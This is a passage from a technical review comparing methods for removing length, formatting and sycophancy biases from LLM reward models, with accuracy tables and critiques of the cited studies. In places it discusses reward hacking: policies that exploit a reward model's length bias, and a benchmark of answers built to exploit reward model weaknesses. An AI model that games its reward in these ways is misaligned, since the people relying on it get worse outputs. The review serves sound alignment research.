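| URM | 83.9 → 72.7 | 73.7 → 72.6 | 53.7 → 67.9 | 70.5 → 71.1 |
| Base-RM | 85.5 → 72.4 | 73.3 → 70.1 | 51.0 → 52.3 | 69.9 → 64.9 |
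| Ins-RM | 90.7 → 75.9 | 75.8 → 75.7 | 43.8 → 52.0 | 70.1 → 67.9 |
| Tulu | 91.9 → 54.2 | 73.8 → 63.4 | 33.9 → 62.3 | 66.5 → 60.0 |

Accuracy on Hard rose in every model, but overall accuracy fell in four of the five. Tulu lost 10.4 points on Normal, compared with 0.2 when SteerRM used Tulu's own features. Base-RM lost 13.1 points on Easy and gained only 1.3 on Hard. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models share features for formatting but use them differently, and that some of the borrowed features help models such as Tulu judge clarity or structure.

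### Editing the last layer within an accuracy budget

BiasReducer limits the loss of accuracy in advance. It edits only the reward head, the model's last layer, and leaves the internal activations unchanged. The reward head computes the score as a weighted sum of those activations plus a constant, or w·h plus a constant, where h is the vector of activations and w is the vector of weights.

Liu and colleagues first train an encoder that turns the activations into readings for seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each attribute a, they compute C_a, the covariance between the activations and the attribute's reading. They then remove part of the weights' component in that direction:

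w_new = w − λ (w·C_a / C_a·C_a) C_a.

At λ = 1, the score no longer correlates with the attribute's reading on the data used to fit the edit. Smaller values of λ remove part of the correlation, and larger ones reverse it. The readings have an average correlation of only 0.55 with direct measurements such as word count, so a score can be uncorrelated with the length reading and still depend on length.

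Liu and colleagues choose λ by trying 12 values up to 2 and keeping the one that changes scores most without lowering accuracy by more than 2 points on 13,172 held-out pairs from the Skywork preference data. For each new dataset, BiasReducer then selects attributes by how strongly they affect the scores, without using preference labels. One version applies a single edit, and another combines up to four, with the same 2-point limit on their total accuracy loss.

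Across five reward models, the combined edits raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard split, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on the superficial-quality subsets of JudgeBiasBench. For ordinary pairs, Liu and colleagues give only an upper limit of 2 points on the loss in accuracy.

Their comparison of different values of λ indicates that the limit often restricted the edit. The change in scores grows in proportion to λ, so the procedure always picks the largest value that the limit allows. For GRM-8B, a larger relative of the GRM that Shinoda and colleagues tested, the single edit gained 9.2 points on RM-Bench's Hard split at the chosen λ and 22.8 at λ = 1. The procedure would have chosen λ = 1 if the limit had allowed it, so more than half of the possible gain on Hard must have required losing over 2 points on ordinary pairs.

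Part of the gain on Arena-StyleConflict may come from overcorrection. For a small Qwen-based reward model, the length edit added 4.0 points at λ = 1 and 16.4 points at the larger λ that the procedure chose. The extra gain may come from penalising length, which raises scores on this test, or from compensating for the imperfect length reading.

Editing the reward model did not noticeably reduce the quality of policies trained with it. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies with GRPO, using either the original or the edited version of one reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate their answers to 100 prompts from 1 to 10. Average quality was 4.53 with the edited model and 4.29 with the original for one policy, and 4.01 and 4.02 for the other. The judge also found fewer answers needlessly long with the edited model (58% instead of 74% for one policy, and 55% instead of 70% for the other).

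### Separating length from correctness

The regression of Huang and colleagues cannot distinguish a bias towards length from a real relationship between length and quality. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, use known correct answers to separate the two. Their model is a critic, a network that predicts during reinforcement learning whether an attempt will succeed. It learned from program-checked solutions to maths problems, and the researchers then used its predictions as the reward for further training. The critic measures correctness and is not meant to match human preferences.

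Long solutions were more often wrong. Of the shortest tenth, 92% were correct, compared with 14% of those that reached the length limit. The critic's lower scores for long solutions were therefore partly justified, but it was also biased towards short ones. Among solutions to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect, score and length had a correlation of −0.43.

To correct for length, Li and colleagues divided 512 solutions into ten groups by length. For each group, they calculated how far above or below the average for all correct solutions its correct solutions scored, did the same for incorrect solutions, and averaged the two differences. They then subtracted the result from the score of every solution in that length range. This preserves the average score difference between correct and incorrect solutions, whereas a regression on length alone would remove part of it.

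The correction still lowered the critic's AUC from 0.959 to 0.941. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. It resembles pairwise accuracy, except that the two solutions can belong to different problems. Some loss is expected even if the correction removes only bias. Correct solutions were usually shorter, so a preference for short ones helped in most comparisons, and removing it lost the comparisons that were right only because of length.

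The correction was also imprecise, because it used the same deductions for correct and incorrect solutions although the bias differed between them. The correlation between score and length went from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct solutions, and from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones. Among correct solutions, the critic still tended to give shorter ones higher scores, but among incorrect solutions it now tended to give longer ones higher scores.

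The raw score had the higher AUC but was not the better reward. In an earlier version of the experiment, a policy trained on uncorrected scores shortened its solutions by 73% within 100 steps, and its accuracy on test problems fell by 17 points. With the correction and a threshold that turned each score into a pass or a fail, solution length stayed within 13% of its starting value for over 300 steps. Without the threshold, a policy trained on corrected scores improved at first, then wrote increasingly long solutions and ended up less accurate than it had started.

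### Do small losses come with small corrections?

RM-Bench allows a rough comparison of how much bias each method removed and how much it lowered accuracy. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy measures sensitivity to style. A gap of zero is close to neutral, and a negative gap indicates overcorrection. The change in Normal accuracy is the best available measure of damage to other signals.

| Reward model and correction | Easy–Hard gap before | Gap after | Change on Normal | Change overall |
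|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, CIRM | 38.6 | 39.9 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| GRM, CIRM | 41.0 | 38.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| GRM, length penalty | 41.0 | 32.8 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| Six models, SteerRM (mean) | 41.9 | 29.5 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| URM, Skywork's features | 30.2 | 4.8 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| GRM, regression | 41.0 | 2.6 | −1.3 | +0.9 |
| FsfairX, regression | 38.6 | −20.4 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Tulu, Skywork's features | 58.0 | −8.1 | −10.4 | −6.5 |
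| Skywork, raw difference | 41.6 | −60.7 | −20.9 | −18.2 |

CIRM may have preserved accuracy because it changed little. It removed 6% of GRM's gap and none of FsfairX's, so its stable accuracy is weak evidence that debiasing does not lower accuracy. SteerRM removed about 30% of the gap on average, a real but partial correction. It targets only Markdown, while the gap also reflects length.

But a large correction does not always lower Normal accuracy much. The regression closed almost all of GRM's gap while lowering Normal accuracy by 1.3 points. Correcting URM with Skywork's features closed most of its gap and lowered Normal accuracy by 1.1 points. Overall accuracy rose in both cases. Stronger corrections did not always lower Normal accuracy further, either. When Sun and colleagues removed more features from Skywork, going from 5 to 50, accuracy on Easy and Hard moved closer together, while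 Normal accuracy stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%.

The large accuracy losses occurred when the correction also disrupted other signals. Correcting with Skywork's features lowered Tulu's Normal accuracy by 10 points but URM's by only 1, although both models ended up near neutral on style. A developer therefore cannot predict the accuracy loss from the amount of bias removed, and has to measure it on matched pairs for each reward model.

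A large correction can lower accuracy more on ordinary preference data than on RM-Bench, because most of the ordinary pairs may be bias-aligned. The full edit lowered GRM-8B's accuracy on the Skywork pairs by more than 2 points, but without separate results for aligned, conflicting and matched pairs, it is impossible to tell how much of that drop was damage.

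## What happens when the training objective penalises the feature?

During training, a developer can add a term to the loss that penalises the reward model's sensitivity to length, formatting or flattery. Training then adjusts all the weights to fit both the labels and the penalty. The model can therefore learn other signs of quality to replace the one it loses, which it can't do if a developer edits it after training. But the penalty also penalises sensitivity to anything that correlates with the feature, including quality.

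### Giving length its own part of the model

Early designs split the reward model in two, trained one part to learn the length bias, and then discarded that part. *Loose lips sink ships* used a product of experts, the technique that lowered accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs in tests by Utama and colleagues. The main expert was a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the bias-only expert had 560 million parameters. The researchers added random noise to the smaller expert's word embeddings, which obscured an answer's meaning but not its length. Training fitted the product of the two experts' outputs to the preference labels, and only the main expert supplied rewards during PPO.

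Multiplying the two experts' probabilities adds their log-odds, so the small expert changes how much the main one learns from each pair. Suppose the small expert favours the longer answer by 1.5 in log-odds, and the main expert still gives both answers equal probability. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the size of the update is proportional to the probability that the combined model gives to the answer people rejected. That probability is 0.18 if people preferred the longer answer and 0.82 if they preferred the shorter one, so the main expert's update is about 4.5 times as large for the bias-conflicting pair.

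The design relies on the small expert, a small model with noisy input, learning the simplest pattern available. Its training does not single out length, so it could also learn simple signs of real quality. *Loose lips sink ships* also warns against relying on held-out accuracy. A reward model that uses a shortcut can be nearly perfect on held-out pairs where the shortcut still works, then fail when PPO changes the answers.

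Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, replaced the second model with a second output. Two linear heads read the same internal state, and produce a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. The ranking loss uses their sum. A further term, in which L is the number of tokens and ρ is the correlation within a training batch, separates them:

|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L).

This term reaches its minimum of −1 when length has no correlation with the quality score and a perfect positive correlation with the length score. The developer then discards the length head.

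The penalty enforces zero correlation, which lowered accuracy in the Gaussian example even when length was strictly spurious. It also pools answers to different prompts. The ranking loss applies only to the sum of the two heads' outputs, so it doesn't train the quality head to rank pairs on its own. Chen and colleagues judged the method mainly by the policies trained with it, which won more comparisons at a given answer length than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

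### The cost on human preference data

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier length corrections lowered accuracy because they ignored legitimate effects of length. For example, someone who asks for an explanation "like I'm five" usually wants detail, whereas someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. The researchers trained reward models on WebGPT and compared their own method, ALBM, with ODIN and with training on a length-balanced version of the data.

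| | Accuracy | Failure rate, preferred answer longer | Failure rate, preferred answer shorter | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 0.51 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | −0.07 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | −0.02 |

Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by which answer won, so the pairs in the second column, which they call length-sensitive, are bias-aligned, and those in the third, which they call length-neutral, are bias-conflicting. A higher failure rate on the length-sensitive pairs therefore doesn't show that those questions needed long answers.

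ODIN lost 25.6 points of accuracy on aligned pairs, where annotators chose the longer answer, and gained 25.1 on conflicting pairs, where they chose the shorter one. Its overall accuracy would therefore have stayed the same if just under 50% of the test pairs had been aligned. For balancing the data, that figure was 52%. The accuracies imply that roughly 59% of the pairs were aligned. On an evenly split test set, balancing the data would have raised accuracy by about 1 point, and ODIN would have lowered it by 0.3. Most of the measured drop therefore arose because annotators chose the longer answer more often than not. If they had good reasons for doing so, the drop means the reward model became worse at judging answers.

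The failure rates also show how often each model chose the longer answer. The uncorrected model did so in about 74% of pairs, compared with about 59% for the annotators. ODIN and the model trained on balanced data did so in 48%, dropping below the annotators' rate. ALBM almost matched that rate, at 60%.

### Letting the prompt decide how much length counts

ALBM keeps the length head and adds a third head that reads only the prompt x and sets a weight p(x):

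score = r_Q + p(x) · r_L.

Suppose a short answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 0, and a long answer has scores of 0.8 and 1.0. If the length score is multiplied by 0.5 and added to the quality score, the long answer wins 1.3 to 1.0. If it is multiplied by 0.1 instead, the short answer wins 1.0 to 0.9. ALBM uses ODIN's correlation term, pushes the weights of the quality and length heads to be orthogonal, and trains each head with its own ranking loss. The quality head therefore has to learn to rank pairs by itself.

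To test whether the weights adapt, Bu and colleagues used forum questions on academia, cooking, baking and law. They lengthened one answer in each pair and shortened the other, then did the reverse, and measured the change in accuracy. Across these topics, ALBM's dependence on length followed the correlation between human ratings and length more closely than ODIN's did.

ALBM's gain over the uncorrected model did not hold everywhere:

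| Accuracy | Uncorrected | Balanced data | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-static (helpful and harmless dialogue) | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Stack | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B as base model | 64.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Vicuna 13B as base model | 63.3% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 62.9% |

Counting the first experiment, ALBM beat both other corrections in all five settings, but it beat the uncorrected model in only two. Its remaining losses were between 0.3 and 1.7 points.

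ODIN did not lose more accuracy when it removed more length bias. On RM-static, it cut the correlation between score and length from 0.66 to 0.23 and lost 0.3 points. With Vicuna 13B, it cut the correlation only from 0.27 to 0.23 but lost 4.6 points. Such a large loss from a small reduction in length bias suggests that the training method damaged other signals.

Bu and colleagues trained policies with PPO and used GPT-4o to compare each corrected policy with the uncorrected one. The ALBM policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, ODIN's policy won 28% and lost 31%, and the balanced-data policy won 25% and lost 45%. The balanced-data policy wrote very short answers, averaging 125 tokens compared with 198 before PPO.

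### Fitting a curve to the bias

A correlation penalty detects only linear relations. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from length alone. Finally, they train the reward model on the preference labels with a penalty for correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the small network's fitted curve follows the bias as it changes.

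The curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed deduction per token would therefore penalise long answers too much or short answers too little.

Zhao and colleagues trained and tested their method, FiMi-RM, on RM-static, where the preferred answer was longer in 58% of test pairs.

| Accuracy | Qwen, all | Qwen, preferred longer | Qwen, preferred shorter | Gemma, all | Gemma, preferred longer | Gemma, preferred shorter |
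|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The break-even formula explains why accuracy fell for one model and rose for the other. FiMi-RM's break-even share was 55% for the Qwen model, below the actual share of 58%, so accuracy fell by 0.4 points. For the Gemma model it was 61%, above the actual share, so accuracy rose by 0.9 points. The Gemma model had more to gain because it started out worse than chance on pairs where the shorter answer was better.

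Zhao and colleagues argue that accuracy fell on aligned pairs because the models stopped using a shortcut, not because they lost ability. This is plausible, because both models' accuracy would have risen on an evenly split test set. But they report no results on pairs of equal length, and they acknowledge that people may genuinely prefer more detailed answers. Their method gave higher win rates than the other three reward models with both best-of-8 selection and DPO, before and after controlling for length.

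### Penalising information about the bias

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalise mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it also captures relations that a correlation misses. Their method, DIR, aims to maximise

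I(predicted preference; prompt and answers) − λ · I(predicted preference; b),

where b records whether the preferred answer is the longer one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Maximising a lower bound on the first term amounts to minimising the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

The second term is too hard to compute, so Li and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. The model computes its prediction from its internal state, so the prediction cannot contain more information about b than that state does. A small classifier predicts b from the difference between the internal states for the two answers. The penalty for a pair is the log-probability the classifier assigns to the true value of b, minus the average log-probability it assigns to the values of b across the batch.

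For example, suppose the preferred answer is longer in half of the batch. If the classifier gives the true value a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −0.105 − (−1.204), or about 1.1. If it gives both values a probability of 0.5, the penalty is zero. The classifier keeps learning to detect length, while the reward model learns an internal state that makes length harder to detect. The penalty is strict because the classifier can also use signs of completeness or correctness that correlate with length.

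Li and colleagues trained on the Skywork preference data and tried seven values of λ from 0.1 to 10. Accuracy on RewardBench peaked at λ = 1 and dropped sharply at 10. Lost luck is an unlikely explanation for the drop, since the preferred answer in RewardBench is more often the shorter one. The results on RM-Bench also point to some lost quality signal:

| Penalty weight | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
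| λ = 1 | 88.9% | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| λ = 10 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 64.4% |

The stronger penalty shrank the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard from 41 points to 10, and lowered accuracy on the style-matched Normal pairs by 2.3 points. Li and colleagues report that total accuracy rose from 69.35% to 70.18%, but the first figure matches the average of the four domains, while the second matches the average of the three splits. Averaged over the splits, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 70.2%.

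At λ = 1, the paper's recommended setting, the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench was 0.468, compared with 0.533 for the ordinary model. Length still accounted for about 22% of the variation in scores, down from 28%. Good accuracy at this setting is therefore little evidence of how removing length bias entirely would affect accuracy. The correlation was calculated across different prompts, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect differences between domains.

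Li and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and tested them on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the DIR policy averaged 66.2%, compared with 63.9% for ALBM, 63.1% for the product of experts and 62.8% for the baseline. Much of the gain over the baseline came from TriviaQA, a trivia test, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Without TriviaQA, the average gain is 0.9 points instead of 3.4. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts, a language model judge preferred the DIR policy to the baseline in 54.3% of comparisons, although its answers were shorter (679 tokens compared with 754).

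### Planted flattery and formatting

Li and colleagues also planted biases, so they knew the feature was spurious. For sycophancy, they used the human-labelled HelpSteer3 data and added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 20%, 40% or 80% of the training pairs. They added the phrase to the preferred answer in 30%, 50% or 70% of these cases, which gives nine settings. The table averages the results over these nine settings.

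| Accuracy | Ordinary model | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test pairs | 85.4% | 87.7% | 87.9% |
| Phrase added to the rejected answer | 85.7% | 88.3% | 90.0% |

InfoRM, an earlier method, compresses the whole internal state without targeting any particular bias. On unaltered pairs it did almost as well as DIR, so most of the gain there probably comes from general regularisation. Targeting the phrase helps mainly when flattery accompanies the worse answer.

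The formatting test started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored answers. Following an earlier study, Li and colleagues added pairs in which the two answers had identical content and the label favoured the one in bold or in list form. These made up about 2% of the training pairs. The ordinary reward model chose the bold version in 89.0% of test pairs and the list in 92.5%. DIR lowered these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%.

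Accuracy rose by 6 to 9 points in three of RewardBench's four sections and fell from 98.3% to 93.0% in the fourth. The unweighted average rose from 84.5% to 88.7%. A method that penalises the correlation with formatting was nearly as neutral and averaged 85.7%.

Deleting the planted pairs also made the model nearly neutral, but accuracy fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points across the four sections. Li and colleagues conclude that deletion weakens what the model learns about quality. It is hard to see why it would, because the responses in each planted pair did not differ in quality. The benchmark may reward formatting, or results may vary by several points between training runs. Neutrality itself cannot account for the loss, because DIR was just as neutral and scored 10 points higher on average.

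### Rewarding relevance to the prompt

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer, without naming a feature to remove. They reason that an answer's relevant content depends on the prompt, whereas padding and flattery could accompany almost any prompt. They train the decoder on four answers to each of 20,000 prompts so that differences in style average out. The reconstruction error s is lower for answers that reflect the prompt better.

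Training then replaces the score difference in the Bradley–Terry loss with

(r_chosen − r_rejected) + k(s_chosen − s_rejected).

If the ordinary loss would produce a reward f, this loss produces f − k·s, which in effect subtracts a penalty for straying from the prompt.

For a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, the share of RewardBench pairs ranked correctly rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The average of the four sections rose less, from 83.1% to 85.4%:

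| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% |
| With the relevance term | 94.7% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |

Accuracy on Safety falls because the method penalises refusals, which reflect the prompt less closely than harmful answers do. Lu and colleagues switch the penalty term off when the preferred answer has a much larger error than the rejected one, but this only partly solves the problem.

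The gain is surprising because the reconstruction error alone identified the preferred answer in only 48.7% of 300 test pairs, about as often as guessing. But a signal that does not predict the label can still improve a model by cancelling an error in another signal. The reconstruction error distinguished the original answer from a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases, so it could offset a reward model's bias towards padding and flattery.

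### Training on bias-free variables

Ng and colleagues remove the bias before training the reward model. They train an autoencoder that compresses each text into a small set of variables, with a penalty that keeps some of them independent of the spurious feature. The reward model learns only from that subset.

In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." accompanied correct answers in 80% of the relevant training cases, and the researchers varied this rate at test time. The method's worst accuracy across the test rates was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 54% for the penalty on score distributions from *Beyond Reward Hacking*. In a second test, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The method's worst accuracy there was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model and 34% for the score-distribution penalty.

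Discarding the biased variables accounted for less than half of the second gain. A reward model trained on all of the autoencoder's variables already reached 55%, and dropping the biased ones added 5 points. The models were small, the biases were artificial, and worst-case accuracy is weak evidence of any loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs.

### Why a penalty can raise accuracy

A reward model that relies on length learns less about content from pairs where length already favours the preferred answer. Suppose length alone gives that answer a reward advantage of 2.0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the model then assigns a probability of only 0.12 to the wrong answer being preferred, so the pair causes a small update. If a penalty removes that advantage and the model has no other basis for choosing, the probability is 0.5, and the pair has about four times as much effect on how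 the model weighs any signals of content it can detect.

This may help explain why the early two-part designs often did worse than later methods. In a product of experts and in ODIN, the length component still contributes to the ranking during training, so the rest of the model learns little from aligned pairs. ALBM avoids this by giving the quality head its own ranking loss. Nobody has yet isolated the effect by removing only that loss from ALBM.

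Matched pairs provide the best evidence that a penalty can improve a reward model's judgement of content. Li and colleagues report RM-Bench results for models trained on HelpSteer3 with planted flattery, where 70% of the planted phrases went to preferred answers:

| Altered training pairs | Penalty | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | 89.0% | 72.8% | 39.9% |
| 40% | Length | 88.7% | 72.4% | 44.3% |
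| 40% | Length and sycophancy | 88.0% | 75.1% | 46.9% |
| 80% | None | 88.8% | 71.0% | 37.6% |
| 80% | Length | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.8% |
| 80% | Length and sycophancy | 88.5% | 72.9% | 45.2% |

Normal accuracy rose by about 2 points in three of the four comparisons with the unpenalised model and fell by 0.4 points in the other. Easy accuracy fell by at most about 1 point. But these penalties were mild and left a gap of more than 40 points between Easy and Hard accuracy.

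Choosing the penalty weight by its benchmark score can also inflate a reported gain. Li and colleagues picked λ = 1 partly because accuracy on RewardBench peaked there, and Lu and colleagues reported the value of k that scored best on the same benchmark. Selection cannot explain all of Lu and colleagues' gain, because three of the four values they tested raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.6 points. The smallest value lowered it by 0.2 points.

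## What happens when the training data are changed?

A developer can also keep the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and change the training pairs by discarding some, adding rewritten ones, adding ties in which neither answer is better, or weighting the existing pairs differently. All of these changes can weaken the link between a spurious feature and the label, but some also weaken the link between quality and the label.

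### Discarding pairs

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues balanced their data by length, discarding pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each size of length gap. This removes at least 11% of the pairs in WebGPT, where the longer answer originally won 55.7% of the time, and at least 19% in Stack. Bu and colleagues' results showed that training on balanced data can lower accuracy by several points.

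The smaller training set may explain some of the loss, but balancing also tends to overcorrect. In the Gaussian example, longer answers still have better content on average after balancing, but they win only half the time, so a reward model can fit the balanced data only by penalising length. The best fit is roughly content minus 0.09 times length. Its accuracy on the original mix of pairs is 74.0%, compared with 74.7% for a score that ignores length. Bu and colleagues' balanced WebGPT model also ended up slightly favouring short answers.

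Filtering out biased pairs can lower accuracy too. In the DIR study, deleting the planted formatting pairs lowered it in every section of RewardBench.

Selecting pairs at a much larger scale has coincided with higher accuracy on all three splits of RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues cite Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models whose developers selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. The version based on Llama 3.1 8B scores 97.0% on the Easy split, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. Sun and colleagues measured 88.9%, 74.9% and 47.3% for its predecessor. The new model had over 300 times as much training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection. Models trained on curated data can also still overcorrect.

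### Adding answers to other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) added pairs instead of discarding them, using answers to other prompts in the same dataset. In some of the new pairs, an answer written for the prompt is labelled better than one written for a different prompt. In others, both answers were written for different prompts and the label is a tie. An answer keeps its length and formatting when it is paired with another prompt, so these features hardly help to predict the new labels.

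They tested this on a model based on Gemma 2 9B that compares two answers directly. Its RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%:

| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% |
| With shuffled answers | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% |

Chat Hard accounts for almost all of the increase, since the gain on Safety barely offsets the losses on Chat and Reasoning. Many of Chat Hard's rejected answers respond to a different instruction, and the shuffled pairs train the model to detect this mismatch. The gain therefore may not come from reduced sensitivity to length or formatting. The 4-point loss on Reasoning is also hard to explain as the loss of a length preference that happened to favor correct answers, because the code pairs that make up most of that section are nearly equal in length.

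### Adding biased versions of rejected answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues created pairs that each target one bias. They started from pairs in the Skywork data in which neither answer had the relevant feature, then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it and left the chosen answer unchanged. For example, a plain, inaccurate rejected answer might become equally inaccurate but full of jargon. They then fine-tuned four existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per bias, adding some ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs for the list and jargon biases.

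Across the five biases, the reward models disagreed with people on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The skew difference, which is the average gap between how often the models and people chose the biased version, fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The average RewardBench score hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose the biased version | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
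|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for sycophancy and lists to overcorrection. The original models chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and chose answers with lists about as often. The method is likely to overcorrect because the worse answer in each new pair always has the feature. In the original Skywork data, by contrast, when only one answer contained a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time.

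Models trained on the combined pairs for length, jargon and vagueness were close to human preferences on jargon, but they still chose the verbose answer 45.2% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. This training lowered the average RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report average scores rather than scores for each of the four sections, so a loss on Chat could have cancelled a gain on Chat Hard, as partly happened with the shuffled answers. The result is good evidence that the average score held up, but weaker evidence that the models judged content as well as before.

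### An average near chance

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) used rewriting on a much larger scale. They sampled 50,000 pairs whose preferred answer was longer. They then had GPT-4o mini write some versions of the answers that changed the length but kept the meaning, and others that made the content worse at the same length.

Kim and colleagues used the first kind of rewrite to detect length bias. Suppose a reward model prefers long answer A to short answer B, but prefers B once A has been cut to B's length. If such reversals occurred in more than half of the comparisons for a pair, they attributed the original preference to length. About 47% of the pairs met this test. For these pairs, they added the shortened A and the original B to the training data, with B labelled as better. They also added pairs from the second kind of rewrite, with the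 original answer labelled as better than its degraded version.

The label for B comes from the reward model's own scores and not from a person. If the reward model judges content badly, some of these labels will be wrong. This is a real concern here, because the model that they fine-tuned was no better than guessing on average:

| Accuracy | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: Chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
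| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| RewardBench: Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| RewardBench: Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| Arena pairs whose preferred answer is much shorter | 24.9% | 49.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that their method reduces length bias without compromising general performance, since the RewardBench average rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. But every result in the right-hand column is close to the 50% expected from random scores, and an average that starts near 50% can hardly show a loss of ability. The model lost 23 points on Chat, the only section where it had been better than chance, and gained where it had been worse than chance.

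The reported score on RewardBench 2 rose from 25.0% to 27.6%, but the original model's five domain scores average 29.3%, so accuracy seems to have fallen. Factuality rose from 36.4% to 46.1%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because training on the degraded rewrites helped the model detect altered facts. Maths fell from 35.0% to 24.4%.

### Separating debiasing from extra training

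Fine-tuning on new pairs can change a reward model's accuracy even if the pairs have nothing to do with a bias. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by fine-tuning a second copy of each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

The method of He and colleagues first looks for biases without a predefined list. A language model compares a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and proposes behaviours that might explain the gap. To test a proposal, another language model adds the behaviour to the low-scoring answer and removes it from the high-scoring one. The proposal passes if the low-scoring answer's score rises and the high-scoring answer's score falls. Training on these outcomes makes later proposals more accurate. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this process identified six suspicious behaviours, including padding, prestigious wording,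 repeating the user's circumstances and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. The researchers then inserted such behaviours into rejected answers, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done.

The tests of bias were JudgeBiasBench and RewardHackBench, which contains answers that exploit known weaknesses of reward models. The test of general ability was JudgeBench, whose labels depend on correctness. Each cell gives the accuracy of the original model, the copy trained on general data and the copy trained on targeted pairs.

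| | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork V2 (1.7B) | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

RM-Mistral-7B lost 1.3 points on JudgeBench after training with the targeted pairs, but it lost 1.9 points in the control, which used only general data, so the loss probably came from further training of any kind. Compared with the control, the targeted pairs changed the three models' JudgeBench accuracy by +0.9, +0.6 and −1.2 points. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of about 350 pairs, so each of these differences would be only two to four pairs. On RewardHackBench, general data alone produced at least 60% of the gain for all three models.

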